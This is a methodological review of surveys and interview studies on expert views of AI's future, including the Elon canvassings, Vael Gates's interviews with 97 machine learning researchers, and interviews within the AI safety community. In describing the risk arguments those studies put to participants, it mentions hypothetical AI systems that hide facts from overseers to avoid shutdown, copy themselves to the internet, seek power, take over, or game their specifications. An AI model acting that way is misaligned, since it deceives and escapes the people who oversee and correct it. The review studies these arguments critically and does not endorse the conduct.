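Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center calls its studies "canvassings" to distinguish them from surveys of a random sample. Part of the invitation list comes from a 2003 study of people who had made predictions about the internet between 1990 and 1995. The university added experts it found in later studies, many of which it ran with the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In autumn 2023 it added more than 1,000 names.

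For the canvassing that followed, reported in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) sent a web questionnaire to 2,000 people, including academics, engineers, consultants, officials and activists, and encouraged them to pass the link on. At least one question was answered by 328 people, while 251 answered multiple-choice questions and 166 answered the open question. The response rate was therefore at most 16%, or 8% for the open question, and lower if any respondents got the link from someone else.

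Among those who gave their main area of interest, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists and 14% futurists or consultants. Only 9% were technology developers or administrators. The canvassing therefore shows more about how people who study and comment on technology see AI than about what AI developers expect.

Respondents first rated how AI would affect 25 aspects of life by 2040, from privacy and elections to shopping and leisure, and answered questions about AGI. They then saw the open question, about how AI would have changed life by 2040, what stood out as most significant, and what people were most likely to gain and lose. Someone who has just rated AI's effect on privacy, warfare and wealth inequality is more likely to write about those topics, so the essays are poor evidence of what these experts would have raised unprompted.

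### From essays to themes

Two people analysed the 166 answers, without help from AI, and arrived at five themes:

- People will have to reimagine what it means to be human.
- Societies must restructure or replace entrenched systems.
- AI could greatly weaken human skills and independence.
- The main danger is what people do with the technology, not the technology itself.
- AI will bring major benefits, especially in medicine, education and research.

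Rainie and Anderson do not say how many essays support each theme. They write that "a large share" of the experts worry more about human misuse than about AI going rogue, and that "some experts" predict a new definition of the human being. The cover drops the word "some": "They say we will have to rethink what it means to be human". The essays support a claim about the range of views, but the cover reads like a claim about how common one view is among all the experts.

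The essays fill most of the 156 pages, so readers can check the themes more easily than in most interview studies and sort the essays differently if they disagree.

The essays are more pessimistic than the ratings. More than half of the respondents expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, transport, daily work, shopping, the economy and environmental protection, but most essays focused on losses. The more worried respondents may have been more likely to write essays, or people may have more to say about dangers than about benefits. Comparing the ratings of the 166 respondents who wrote essays with those of the other respondents would help explain the difference.

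The five themes also barely reflect how divided the group was about extreme risks, and a reader who saw only the themes might conclude that hardly anyone took existential risk seriously. When asked whether AGI could one day threaten humanity's existence, 48% thought it at least somewhat likely and 46% thought it unlikely. They were similarly split over whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had arrived, with 45% finding this likely and 49% unlikely.

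### Experts beside the American public

In October 2023, while the canvassing was under way, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,021 American adults many of the same questions. Ipsos recruits its panel by picking telephone numbers and home addresses at random, and gives a computer and internet connection to members who lack them.

The experts were much more hopeful about work. Some 72% expected AI to do more good than harm to people's day-to-day tasks, compared with 31% of the public. They also seemed more worried about privacy, where 79% expected mostly harm, compared with 66%. But the published table for the public includes a "not sure" column, which the experts' table does not. The last column below leaves out the members of the public who were unsure or refused to answer:

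| Expected effect of AI by 2040 | Experts | Public | Public with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good for day-to-day work | 72% | 31% | 38% |
| Mostly bad for privacy | 79% | 66% | 80% |
| Mostly bad for job opportunities | 43% | 55% | 69% |
| Mostly bad for basic human rights | 54% | 41% | 59% |

The gap on privacy disappears, and the public becomes the more worried group on human rights. The difference over work remains large. This adjustment is rough, since people who are unsure might lean differently from everyone else if pressed, but it shows how much an answer option can affect the results.

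Even when the options match, there is a more basic difference in whom the two percentages represent. The public's 31% is an estimate for a defined population, American adults. For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. The experts' 72% describes only the roughly 250 people who chose to reply. It is not an estimate for a wider population, because nobody has a list of all the world's "technology experts". The experts also came from many countries, so part of any gap could reflect where people live.

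### The 2026 edition

The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) invited more than 4,000 people to its newest expert canvassing between December 2025 and February 2026, and published the results in April 2026. According to the news release for the report, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), 386 people responded, fewer than one in ten, and 251 of them answered the open question. More than 160 of these answers were detailed essays.

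Some 82% of the experts said AI would play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years. The "vast majority" also wanted leaders to build a coordinated "resilience infrastructure", including independent safety audits before companies release AI systems and more support for communities. Many worried less about a sudden catastrophe than about people slowly handing over their judgement to AI.

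The topic probably encouraged this agreement. Lee Rainie, the centre's director, told Elon News Network (*Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact*, 2026) that the team had wanted to examine AI's challenges more constructively. Asking how people can become resilient to AI implies that they need to withstand it, so anyone who rejected that premise had less reason to write an essay.

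The respondents went beyond the question, however. Rainie said the team had been thinking about the resilience of individuals and was surprised when the experts insisted that institutions had to act first. A multiple-choice question about personal coping skills would not have revealed this view.

### People known for their opinions

Both programmes relied on public prominence to find participants. Elon's list began partly with people who had already published predictions, and Kruel looked for researchers who were famous or had written relevant papers. People who expect AI to change everything, or who think the subject is nonsense, have a reason to publish, while an engineer who expects steady progress has less to write about and is harder to find.

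Kruel published participants' answers under their names, with their permission. Elon lets respondents remain anonymous and describe their background instead, but more than 100 contributors to the 2023 report appear by name, often with a company or book title. Names let readers judge a person's expertise and interests, and check forecasts later. In 2011, for example, Legg told LessWrong there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and TIME cited his answer years later.

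People who answer under their own names also have a reason to be careful, or to perform. One LessWrong reader suspected that researchers would treat Kruel like a journalist and try to reassure the public, but might speak differently at a professional conference. When readers criticised the answers, one participant complained that they now thought he was an idiot, and another joked about withdrawing. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a post by the AI research institute IIIM, later promoted two researchers' replies as a way to dispel misconceptions about AI.

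A respondent who writes three pages has more influence than one who writes three lines, even though each is only one person. A striking phrase is also more likely than a cautious answer to end up in the summary.

Rainie and Anderson call their canvassing "nonscientific" because the sample is not random, which is its main limitation. They justify the method by the centre's mission, which is to collect and share diverse ideas that can inform public debate and policy. Prominent commentators are well suited to that because they can raise possibilities that fifty randomly chosen engineers might never mention. In the 2026 edition, for example, Nigel Cameron predicted that institutions would keep lowering the retirement age to hold employment up as AI eliminated jobs, and the forecaster Paul Saffo expected people to lose the habit of being alone.

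The centre claims more in its headlines than in its mission. In the 2026 executive summary, it writes that "hundreds of global technology experts call for radical change", which encourages readers to think the respondents speak for a profession. Repeating the canvassing does little to support that reading, because some of the same people return. Tracey Follows, Greg Sherwin and Stephan Adelson contributed in both 2023 and 2026, and Dyer, who had answered Kruel more than a decade earlier, contributed in 2023.

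## Ninety-seven machine learning researchers on advanced AI

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and the risks of very advanced systems. Gates found 92 of them through the 2021 submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, and the other five through outside recommendations, so fame played almost no part in the selection.

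Among interview studies of the future of AI, this one comes closest to a survey sample. Gates started from a defined list and interviewed enough people to make counting their answers worthwhile. Interviews with 92 people chosen independently at random would have less than a 1% chance of missing a view held by 5% of the population. But very few of the people Gates invited accepted, Gates argued with many of those who did, and the published percentages depend heavily on how the analysts counted people who contradicted themselves.

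### Invitations and refusals

Gates picked the 92 conference authors at random, according to *Interviews*, the project's website. It is less clear whether they were picked from everyone who submitted a paper or only from those whose papers were accepted. In *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022), a talk at Stanford, Gates described emailing researchers with accepted papers, but later referred to submitted papers. The difference matters because both conferences reject most submissions.

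The email offered payment and introduced Gates as a postdoctoral fellow studying how "productive and active AI researchers" saw AI and the future of their field. It gave example questions, such as what the largest benefits and risks of AI were. Gates left risks from advanced AI out of the email so that it would not mainly attract people who already cared about them. This is an advantage over Elon University's 2026 canvassing, which asked people how to become resilient to AI.

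Even so, the response rate among the conference authors was usually below 5%, as Gates recalled in a discussion on LessWrong. The talk and the posts about the interviews don't include the number of invitations or the sum paid. At a rate of 5%, 92 acceptances would have required 1,840 invitations, and at 3% about 3,070. Gates thought the low rate skewed the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money.

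Inviting people at random could not prevent this nonresponse bias. If three-quarters of the 5% who accept hold some view, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 4% to about 99%, depending on what the other 95% think. Neither extreme is plausible, but the interviews alone can't narrow the range.

The 97 interviews also combine two studies. An ethics board oversaw the larger one, in which 86 conference authors took part. The other 11 people, as Gates explained in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), agreed in advance to the publication of their anonymised transcripts, and Gates paid them more. Six were conference authors and five were the recommended researchers, who were generally more senior and had thought about AI safety far more than most. Including these five makes little difference to the percentages. For instance, 73 of the 97 participants (75%)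 expected advanced AI to arrive eventually. Without the five, the figure would be between 74% and 79%.

### Who took part

Of the 97 participants, 87 were men (90%), eight were women and two were recorded as "other". Their median age was about 30, estimated from the year they finished their first degree. About 68% worked in academia, 22% in industry and 7% in both, and the rest worked at research institutes. Fourteen of those in industry worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees.

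Fifty-seven participants worked in the United States, nine in Canada and seven in the UK. Only four worked in China, although 11 had taken their first degree there.

In the talk, Gates described most participants as PhD students in their fifth or sixth year. The final count of PhD students was lower, at 38, alongside ten assistant professors, eight postdoctoral researchers and three full professors. The group was still young, as expected at conferences where students write many of the papers. Gates thought the sample roughly matched the people who work in the field. Comparing the participants with the conferences' published author lists would test this and show, for example, whether researchers in the US were more likely to accept an interview.

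### From open questions to arguments

Gates held the interviews over Zoom and began with open questions about participants' work, what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world might look like in at least 50 years. Most had never thought that far ahead. Their worries included biased algorithms, surveillance, military uses, manipulation through social media and another "AI winter", a long period in which progress stalls. These early answers are the study's best evidence of what the researchers would raise unprompted, because Gates had not yet presented any arguments.

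Gates introduced the next question at length, describing how the field had gone in ten years from the start of the deep learning boom to GPT-3, a language model that could write text, translate and do some coding and mathematics. Gates said that with more money and talent and better hardware, AI might eventually be able to do every current human job, including those of scientists and chief executives, or it might hit a limit and need a new approach. Gates then asked whether the participant thought such systems would ever exist and, if so, when. Gates called them AGI for short but never defined the term precisely.

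Gates then presented two arguments for risk and asked what the participant thought of each. Both involved an imaginary AI that runs a company:

- **The alignment problem.** The owner tells the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Since nobody knows how to turn human values into a mathematical goal, the AI may pursue something other than what its designers meant, and this is dangerous.
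- **Instrumental incentives.** People must approve the AI's plans on the basis of a one-page memo. The AI notices that certain facts make them shut it down, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody gave it a wish to survive, but it can't reach its goal if it is switched off. A highly intelligent system would therefore have a reason to resist being shut down or limited, and this is dangerous.

Each argument makes two claims, one about how an AI will behave and one about how dangerous that is. People can accept one and reject the other, and a label such as "valid" or "invalid" can't record that. For example, when Gates put the second argument to the audience at the Stanford talk, somebody agreed about the incentive but was unsure about the danger.

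When time allowed, Gates finished by asking whether participants had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, what would lead them to work on alignment, and whether the interview had changed their minds. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

### When advanced AI would arrive

In *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023), Shermohammed and Gates report that 75% of participants said at some point in the conversation that AGI would arrive. Among those who gave a time, 32% said within 50 years, 40% 50 to 200 years, and 18% more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range. The figures add up to more than 100% because some participants gave more than one answer.

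The 32% excludes everyone who said only that AGI would never come. Of all 97 participants, 23 (24%) at some point gave a date within 50 years.

Participants who expected AGI never to arrive most often said they could not see current progress leading to it. Others thought that human creativity or biology was special, that AI would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain. Some expected people to see the danger and stop developing it.

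These views date from early 2022. Gates finished the larger set of interviews on 4 March, a few weeks before Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, two unusually versatile models, and about nine months before ChatGPT. Researchers who doubted AGI because of the progress they had seen by then had the most reason to reconsider later. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also began during the interviews, and Gates thought it may have made participants more concerned about threats to humanity in general.

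Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a time when it might. In their analysis of subfields, Shermohammed and Gates needed a single answer from each person. They gave priority to a wide range, if the participant had mentioned one, and otherwise to the soonest date. The right-hand column below shows what happens if the date furthest in the future takes priority instead, with "never" counted as the furthest of all:

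| Time until AGI | All answers counted | Soonest date counted | Furthest date counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 years | 23 | 19 | 16 |
| 50 to 200 years | 29 | 24 | 21 |
| Over 200 years | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| Very wide range | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Never | 30 | 21 | 30 |
| No answer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

About as many researchers expected AGI within 50 years as expected it never to come, if the soonest date in each transcript is counted. Counting the furthest date in the same transcripts instead, nearly twice as many said never as said within 50 years.

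The order in which people said these things would help to choose between the rules. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of the nine people who said both "never" and a date, and found that the date came later each time. These four may have changed their minds, or they may have meant "not in any future I can imagine" when they said "never" and given a date only when Gates pressed them. Counting everyone's first and last answers separately would distinguish what they believed when they arrived from what they believed after the discussion, but the published tables mix the two.

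### Valid, invalid or both

The counts for the two arguments for risk also overlap. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point. Those counts add up to 113, so at least 18 people must have said both.

To compare groups of researchers, the analysts put everyone into one category. Anyone who ever called the argument valid counted as "valid", whatever else they said, and everyone else counted as "invalid or other". The result was 55 valid and 40 invalid or other. Under the opposite rule, by which any "invalid" wins, the majority disappears:

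| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Said both | at least 18 | at least 15 |
| Share in favour if any "valid" wins | 58% | 60% |
| Share in favour if any "invalid" wins | at most 39% | at most 44% |

In their summary, Shermohammed and Gates write only that participants were "pretty split" on both arguments, which is fair under either rule. A reader who took the figures 55 and 40 from the detailed analysis could wrongly conclude that most machine learning researchers accepted the argument.

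The result is also less favourable on a stricter measure. Of the 68 academics who responded to both arguments, 44% called both valid at some point.

The rule may also hide a difference in how readily researchers accepted two of the arguments. Gates, who conducted the interviews, said in the talk, before the full analysis was finished, that researchers were much less willing to agree with the argument about incentives than with the one about alignment. In the final count, the two arguments have equal support. Perhaps Gates's impression was wrong, or perhaps people agreed with the incentives argument more reluctantly and with more reservations. The count can't show which explanation is right, because a grudging "that might happen" and an enthusiastic yes both count as agreement.

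The objections are more informative than the percentages. Many participants expected researchers to solve alignment in the normal course of developing AI, though Shermohammed and Gates warn that this category covers a wide mix of remarks. Others said that companies would test systems before releasing them, or that AI did not need to be perfectly aligned. Some pointed out that humans are not aligned with one another either. The most common replies to the argument about incentives were that designers would not give an AI such a goal and that humans or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen people considered misuse of AI a bigger problem than misaligned AI, and 11 thought other threats to humanity were more dangerous.

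Different things would settle these objections. Someone who trusts testing might change their mind if a system behaved well in tests and badly afterwards. Someone who thinks humans are just as badly aligned would need a reason to think AI is different. Gates offered three such reasons in the talk: advanced AI could be more powerful than almost any person, its values could be much stranger because it does not share human biology and culture, and people can still choose how to build it.

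### Tags and taggers

The counts also depend on how two people labelled, or "tagged", the transcripts. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the tagging, and Gates helped and made occasional corrections. The analysts acknowledge that the work was somewhat haphazard. The taggers could see information that might have influenced their decisions, and Gates did not check every tag. Unlike in the study by Guest and colleagues, no two people coded the same transcripts independently, so it is unknown how often another tagger would have chosen differently.

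Some of these decisions are hard. For example, the participant in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist, said they "completely agree" with the alignment argument, but their main reason was that society could never settle on a goal for the AI and that companies and governments already abuse people. This is more a political objection to putting an AI in charge than a technical worry about building one, but both would count as "valid".

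The same participant's reply to the argument about incentives is even harder to label. They said the outcome depends on the goal designers choose, and found it "pretty ridiculous" that anyone would have an AI maximise profit instead of happiness. They then said that simple goals lead to terrible results in large, complex systems. A tagger could reasonably label the reply "valid", "invalid" or both.

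Even participants' areas of research were difficult to label. The analysts labelled them once from the interviews and once from participants' websites and Google Scholar profiles, and the two sets of labels did not match well. With the interview labels, 55% of about ten deep learning researchers never called the alignment argument valid, which made them more sceptical than participants overall, but the online labels put 26 people in the group and made it less sceptical than participants overall, at 35%.

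In another post, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates advises readers not to trust the comparisons between areas of research. Gates is more confident in the finding that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.37. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand tests.

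But the analysts looked for correlations between about 30 characteristics of the participants and a dozen answers, or roughly 370 pairs. Chance alone should make about 18 of these pairs pass the usual 5% threshold, and with the interview labels, 17 did. One correlation as strong as the one with university rank would not be surprising among so many tests either, and the analysts advise caution for this reason. The result might be real, but researchers would have to replicate it in a new sample.

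### Questions for the receptive

Gates did not ask everyone every question. Gates added or dropped some questions as the study went on, ran out of time in some long conversations, and skipped certain questions depending on how interested or frustrated the participant seemed. Only 28 people discussed AI policy, for instance, and Gates was more likely to raise it with people who seemed passionate about it.

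Gates tended not to ask participants about working on AI alignment if they thought AGI would never happen or rejected the arguments for risk. Of the 97 participants, 55 gave some kind of response. Thirteen were potentially interested, which is 24% of those who responded and 13% of all participants. The second figure may be closer to the true level of interest, since the people Gates skipped had mostly shown little sympathy for the topic. Almost all 13 attached conditions, such as learning more first or having a specific research problem to work on.

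The skipping also gave the misleading impression that accepting the alignment argument makes people more willing to work on alignment. Among everyone who called the argument valid at some point, 21% were interested in working on alignment or already did, compared with 10% of those who never called it valid. But a third of the first group had no answer to the question about work, compared with two-thirds of the second. Among people who did answer, the shares were practically the same (12 of 37 and 4 of 13).

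The answers also don't show that the argument makes no difference. The 13 people who did not accept it but still answered were probably more open to the topic than the 27 who gave no answer, so they are weak evidence about sceptics in general. Because the questioning was selective, the relationship can't be measured in either direction.

Another counting rule lowered the number of people who appeared willing to work on safety. Some participants said they already did, but meant present-day problems such as privacy or fairness. Gates had meant the long-term risks of advanced AI, so the analysts counted these replies as "no". In its final tally, *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* puts 35 people under "no", but only 30 ever said no, so at least five of the 35 had answered yes to a question they understood differently.

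Gates came to doubt that the question measured sympathy for the arguments at all. Researchers may have thought it asked whether they had enough freedom to start a new project close to their existing work. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* answered in much this way, saying that they needed little convincing about the risk, but that their own field did not contribute to it and they had their own interests and priorities.

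There were good reasons for skipping questions. A paid volunteer who has just explained why AGI is impossible may be annoyed by a question about joining the effort to make it safe, and may then give shorter answers or end the call. An interviewer who mainly wants a good conversation should be free to adapt. But skipping questions becomes a problem when someone turns the answers into percentages. Gates could have avoided this by asking everybody the same two or three questions and treating the rest as optional.

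### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed the 86 participants in the larger study to ask for permission to publish their transcripts. The email also contained two yes-or-no questions, on whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

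Those are large numbers for a single conversation with a stranger. But participants didn't have to say what the effect was, so a researcher could answer yes after becoming more worried about AI, or after finding the arguments weak and becoming less worried. Comments that some participants added convinced Gates that the answers meant something to many of them, but Gates concedes that it is hard to know what the effects or actions were.

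In the follow-up, 45% of the 47 people who had called the alignment argument valid reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the other 35. The interview therefore seems to have affected people who did not accept the argument at least as much as those who did, perhaps because it was newer to them. Almost everyone who reported a new action had never heard of AI alignment before.

"Lasting effect" also seems to include something weaker than a change of mind. During the interviews, Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If nobody else changed their mind, the share falls to 25% of all 97 interviewees. Of the 19 people who said no and later answered the follow-up, seven still reported a lasting effect. They may have just kept thinking about the subject.

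Of the 13 people who had expressed interest in alignment research, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. If they had acted as often as those who had said no, about three would have done so. With so few people, this could be chance, but it suggests that polite interest at the end of a friendly conversation poorly predicts what a researcher will do.

The follow-up also had no comparison group. Some participants might have changed their beliefs or work between March and July even without the interviews, since several striking new AI models came out in those months. Emailing the same questions to conference authors who had never been interviewed would have helped estimate how many.

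### An interviewer with a point of view

Gates did not hide having a position. When the neuroscientist asked at the end what the interview was for, Gates answered that they belonged to the AI alignment community and wanted to know what researchers thought of its arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the conversations to therapy, saying that in both, the relationship between the two people affects how open they are to change. Shermohammed and Gates end their analysis with advice for "field builders", people who try to draw researchers into AI safety.

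This is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to know what machine learning researchers believed in early 2022. Participants had several reasons to agree with the interviewer, who was likeable, was paying them, and knew more about the subject than most of them did. The neuroscientist explained what AI safety meant to them, then asked whether that was correct. Later, when they objected to an AI that maximises profit, Gates told them they were "ahead of the game".

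Gates also challenged participants' doubts more than their agreement. Some participants thought machines could never match human creativity, and in the talk Gates recalled telling them that evolution had produced humans and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution. When participants said they would simply switch off a dangerous AI, Gates replied that it might expect this and copy itself to the internet. The neuroscientist's doubts about AGI led Gates to ask a series of questions about how much DeepMind and OpenAI had already achieved, but Gates did not push back as much when the neuroscientist agreed with the alignment argument.

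Counting participants as agreeing if any of their responses was "valid" pushes the results in the same direction. The count includes participants who objected but conceded the point after hearing Gates's reply, as well as those who agreed at first but then thought of a serious objection.

However, these conversations had an advantage over a questionnaire, because nearly six in ten participants had never heard of AI alignment. A questionnaire would have recorded their reaction to a sentence or two, and some of them would have pictured the Terminator or a conscious machine. Gates could explain that the arguments require neither, and participants could ask questions and test their objections. An opinion formed this way may be a better guide to what researchers will think once they know the subject well.

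The interviews would have been a fair test of considered opinion if participants had heard the best arguments on both sides. Gates had prepared the case for concern and practised it in dozens of interviews, while most participants had to improvise the case against it. Being unable to answer an argument on the spot is not necessarily a good reason to accept it. A fairer design would record each participant's opinion before and after the discussion, and randomly assign some participants to an interviewer who thinks the risks are exaggerated. If both interviewers persuaded people equally well, that would suggest the interviewers influenced opinions more than the arguments did.

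Gates went on to use one-to-one conversations mainly for outreach, and founded Arkose, an organisation that encouraged experienced machine learning professionals to work on AI safety. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 of them and reported that 78% said the first call had accelerated their involvement. It then closed for lack of funding. An earlier funding appeal had put the figure at 79%, but only 52% of the people Arkose called had completed the feedback form. If the calls made no difference to the others, the share of all those called was about 41%.

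The original interviews can still be useful for research because eighty-three participants agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Two of the researchers, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, allowed Gates to publish theirs under their names. Someone could separate what participants said before Gates made the case for risk from what they said afterwards, and have two people code the answers independently.

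## Interviews within the AI safety community

Gates had to explain why advanced AI might be dangerous before asking researchers what they thought, and the explanation may have influenced their answers. Two other projects largely avoided this problem by interviewing people who already worked on AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about what they expected from AI and what their community should do about it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) draws on interviews with six researchers about how strong the evidence of danger is.

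### Seventeen experts on the big picture

McLean wanted to record opinions that people in AI safety discuss over lunch but seldom write down. The interviews took place between March 2023 and February 2024 and covered five main questions:

- What will the first human-level AI look like?
- Could AI cause an existential catastrophe, and if so, how?
- If the AI safety community prevented such a catastrophe, what did it do?
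- Which research direction or other activity would reduce the risk most?
- What big mistakes has the community made?

McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a human. Most participants understood an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which does not require extinction. McLean asked them to rely on their own reasoning rather than defer to others. The wording changed during the project, and participants sometimes understood the same question differently.

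McLean looked for interviewees with varied opinions and backgrounds, senior people, and people who were easy to reach. This was closer to purposive sampling, though McLean calls it "pseudo-random". The introduction to *Big Picture AI Safety* names all 17 interviewees. Five worked at frontier AI companies, three of them at Google DeepMind. Three were at universities, and most of the others worked for non-profit organisations. Two came from FAR AI, the research non-profit that funded the project, and one of them, chief executive Adam Gleave, also commented on drafts. McLean acknowledges the funding but does not list this overlap among the study's limitations.

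Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, took part. McLean approached some of its staff, but none were available. This was a serious gap, because many participants criticised MIRI and McLean had little opportunity to hear its side.

One reader of the introduction also objected that the list favoured AI companies, the funder Open Philanthropy and groups close to it. Only six of the 17 worked directly for an AI company or Open Philanthropy, so the objection depends on which of the other 11 count as close to Open Philanthropy. Another reader doubted that "representative" meant anything here, since a sample could weight everyone in the field equally or give influential people more weight.

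Several participants asked who belonged to "the AI safety community". According to *What should AI safety be trying to achieve?*, a post on part of the results, McLean usually answered that it was everyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe due to AI. Under that definition, nearly all members will think such a catastrophe is possible, because few people try to prevent something they consider impossible. McLean acknowledges that everyone interviewed already took the idea at least somewhat seriously.

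One participant spoke in March 2023, 14 months before McLean published the results. Five spoke before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and 12 after it, so some answers about regulation may reflect a political situation that had already changed.

### What "N respondents" means

McLean often reports results in the form "7 respondents thought X" and warns that this does not mean the other ten disagreed. Topics varied between interviews, so many participants never discussed X. Such a result means that at least seven people held the view and thought it important enough to bring up.

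Suppose that in 17 interviews, eight people raise a worry about AI-designed viruses without prompting. Three others reject the worry when the interviewer mentions it, and the subject never comes up with the remaining six. A researcher could accurately report any of these results:

- 47% of participants raised the worry (8 of 17).
- 73% of participants with a known opinion shared the worry (8 of 11).
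- At least eight participants shared the worry.

Between eight and 14 of the 17 participants share the worry, or 47% to 82%. The 73% figure covers only the 11 who discussed it and is probably too high for the whole group, because people who share a worry can bring it up themselves, while people who reject it usually mention it only if asked. The six who said nothing about it therefore probably share it less often than the other 11. If two of them do, the total is ten, or 59%.

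McLean's own results leave many opinions unknown:

| View | For | Against | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble language models such as GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| A misaligned AI could take over | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Regulation could help prevent a catastrophe | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Interpretability (working out how neural networks function inside) is a top research priority | 6 | 2 | 9 |
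| Slowing down AI development would help | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a mistake | 3 | 1 | 13 |

Takeover by a misaligned AI was the most common disaster story. Of the nine participants with a recorded opinion on it, seven (78%) accepted it to some degree. Those seven were only 41% of all 17 participants, but this doesn't show that most participants doubted the story, because eight had no recorded opinion.

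The results in the last two rows can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. When McLean asked how to prevent a catastrophe, the participants who mentioned slowing AI down favoured it by three to one, but those who mentioned campaigning for a pause in response to a question about mistakes opposed it by three to one. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind, for example, would prefer slower progress but considers the proposals for a pause a panicked response. McLean notes that the pause debate did not come up in the other interviews, so from three to 16 participants may have opposed such a campaign.

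The six votes for interpretability also depend on whom McLean invited. At least two participants led interpretability teams, and a sample with more policy researchers might have put governance first.

Some of the data are less precise than they appear. McLean writes that six people stressed spreading a safety mindset among AI developers, then refers to them as "those 7". McLean also charted participants' views on how many major breakthroughs human-level AI still requires, but asked only some of them directly and guessed the others' answers from the feel of the conversation.

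### Criticism from inside the community

Nine participants, the largest count in the study, thought the community relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and of the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence*. Turner objected to Bostrom's warning that training an AI with rewards will make it pursue the reward itself, arguing that this may happen to some systems but is not inherent to the method. Jamie Bernardi, a co-founder of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, pointed out that modern AI gets its abilities mainly from huge amounts of data. If such a system seeks power, it may have learned to do so from humans rather than by working out that power is useful.

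Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended MIRI's older theoretical research, arguing that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. But Hubinger thought that by 2024 the best work was all empirical. The disagreement was therefore more about the community's history than about what it should do next. Participants from MIRI might have disagreed on both questions.

Eight participants called the community too insular. Some said it had dismissed researchers who study present harms such as racism and sexism, although both groups want independent audits and more testing. Others said it published too much on its own forums and too little in academic journals, or that it ignored the social sciences. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, argued that many technical researchers treat "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares, while social scientists think people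 produce norms by interacting.

Five participants thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. All three were founded partly out of concern about safety, and competition between them may encourage them to cut corners. Daniel Filan, a doctoral candidate, compared this to a world in which people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT let the public experience AI and drew policymakers' attention.

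One reader suspected that these complaints came from two camps criticising each other, one wanting less theory, fewer extreme views and no pause, and the other wanting more independence from the companies and more work on policy. The named quotations only partly fit this. Gleave disliked long abstract arguments but also wanted more voices independent of the companies, and Bernardi criticised both the old theories and the community's distrust of governments. McLean does not publish a table of who made which criticism, so the counts alone can't show whether the reader was right.

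### Six researchers on the strength of the evidence

*Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports interviews on a narrower subject, conducted in 2023 by Hadshar, a visiting researcher at AI Impacts. AI Impacts contacted researchers it knew or had heard of at AI companies, safety organisations and universities. It had no systematic procedure for choosing them and expected this to introduce substantial bias.

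Each interview had four core questions. Participants introduced themselves, gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, described the evidence they found most convincing, and summed up the state of the evidence overall. Most of the time went on the most convincing evidence, with follow-up questions about particular ways AI could go wrong:

- In specification gaming, an AI satisfies the literal goal but not the intended one. OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.
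- In goal misgeneralisation, an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Researchers trained an AI in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to that corner instead of to the cheese.
- In power-seeking, an AI tries to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

AI Impacts has published summaries of three interviews, but the probabilities in them are hard to compare because they cover different periods and outcomes. In *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. In *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, of Google DeepMind, put it at about 10% over the next 15 years, so her figure for 2100 must be at least that high and may be much higher. In *Interview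 on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous researcher at a major AI company gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that humans would permanently lose power, so the extinction figure alone understates this researcher's pessimism.

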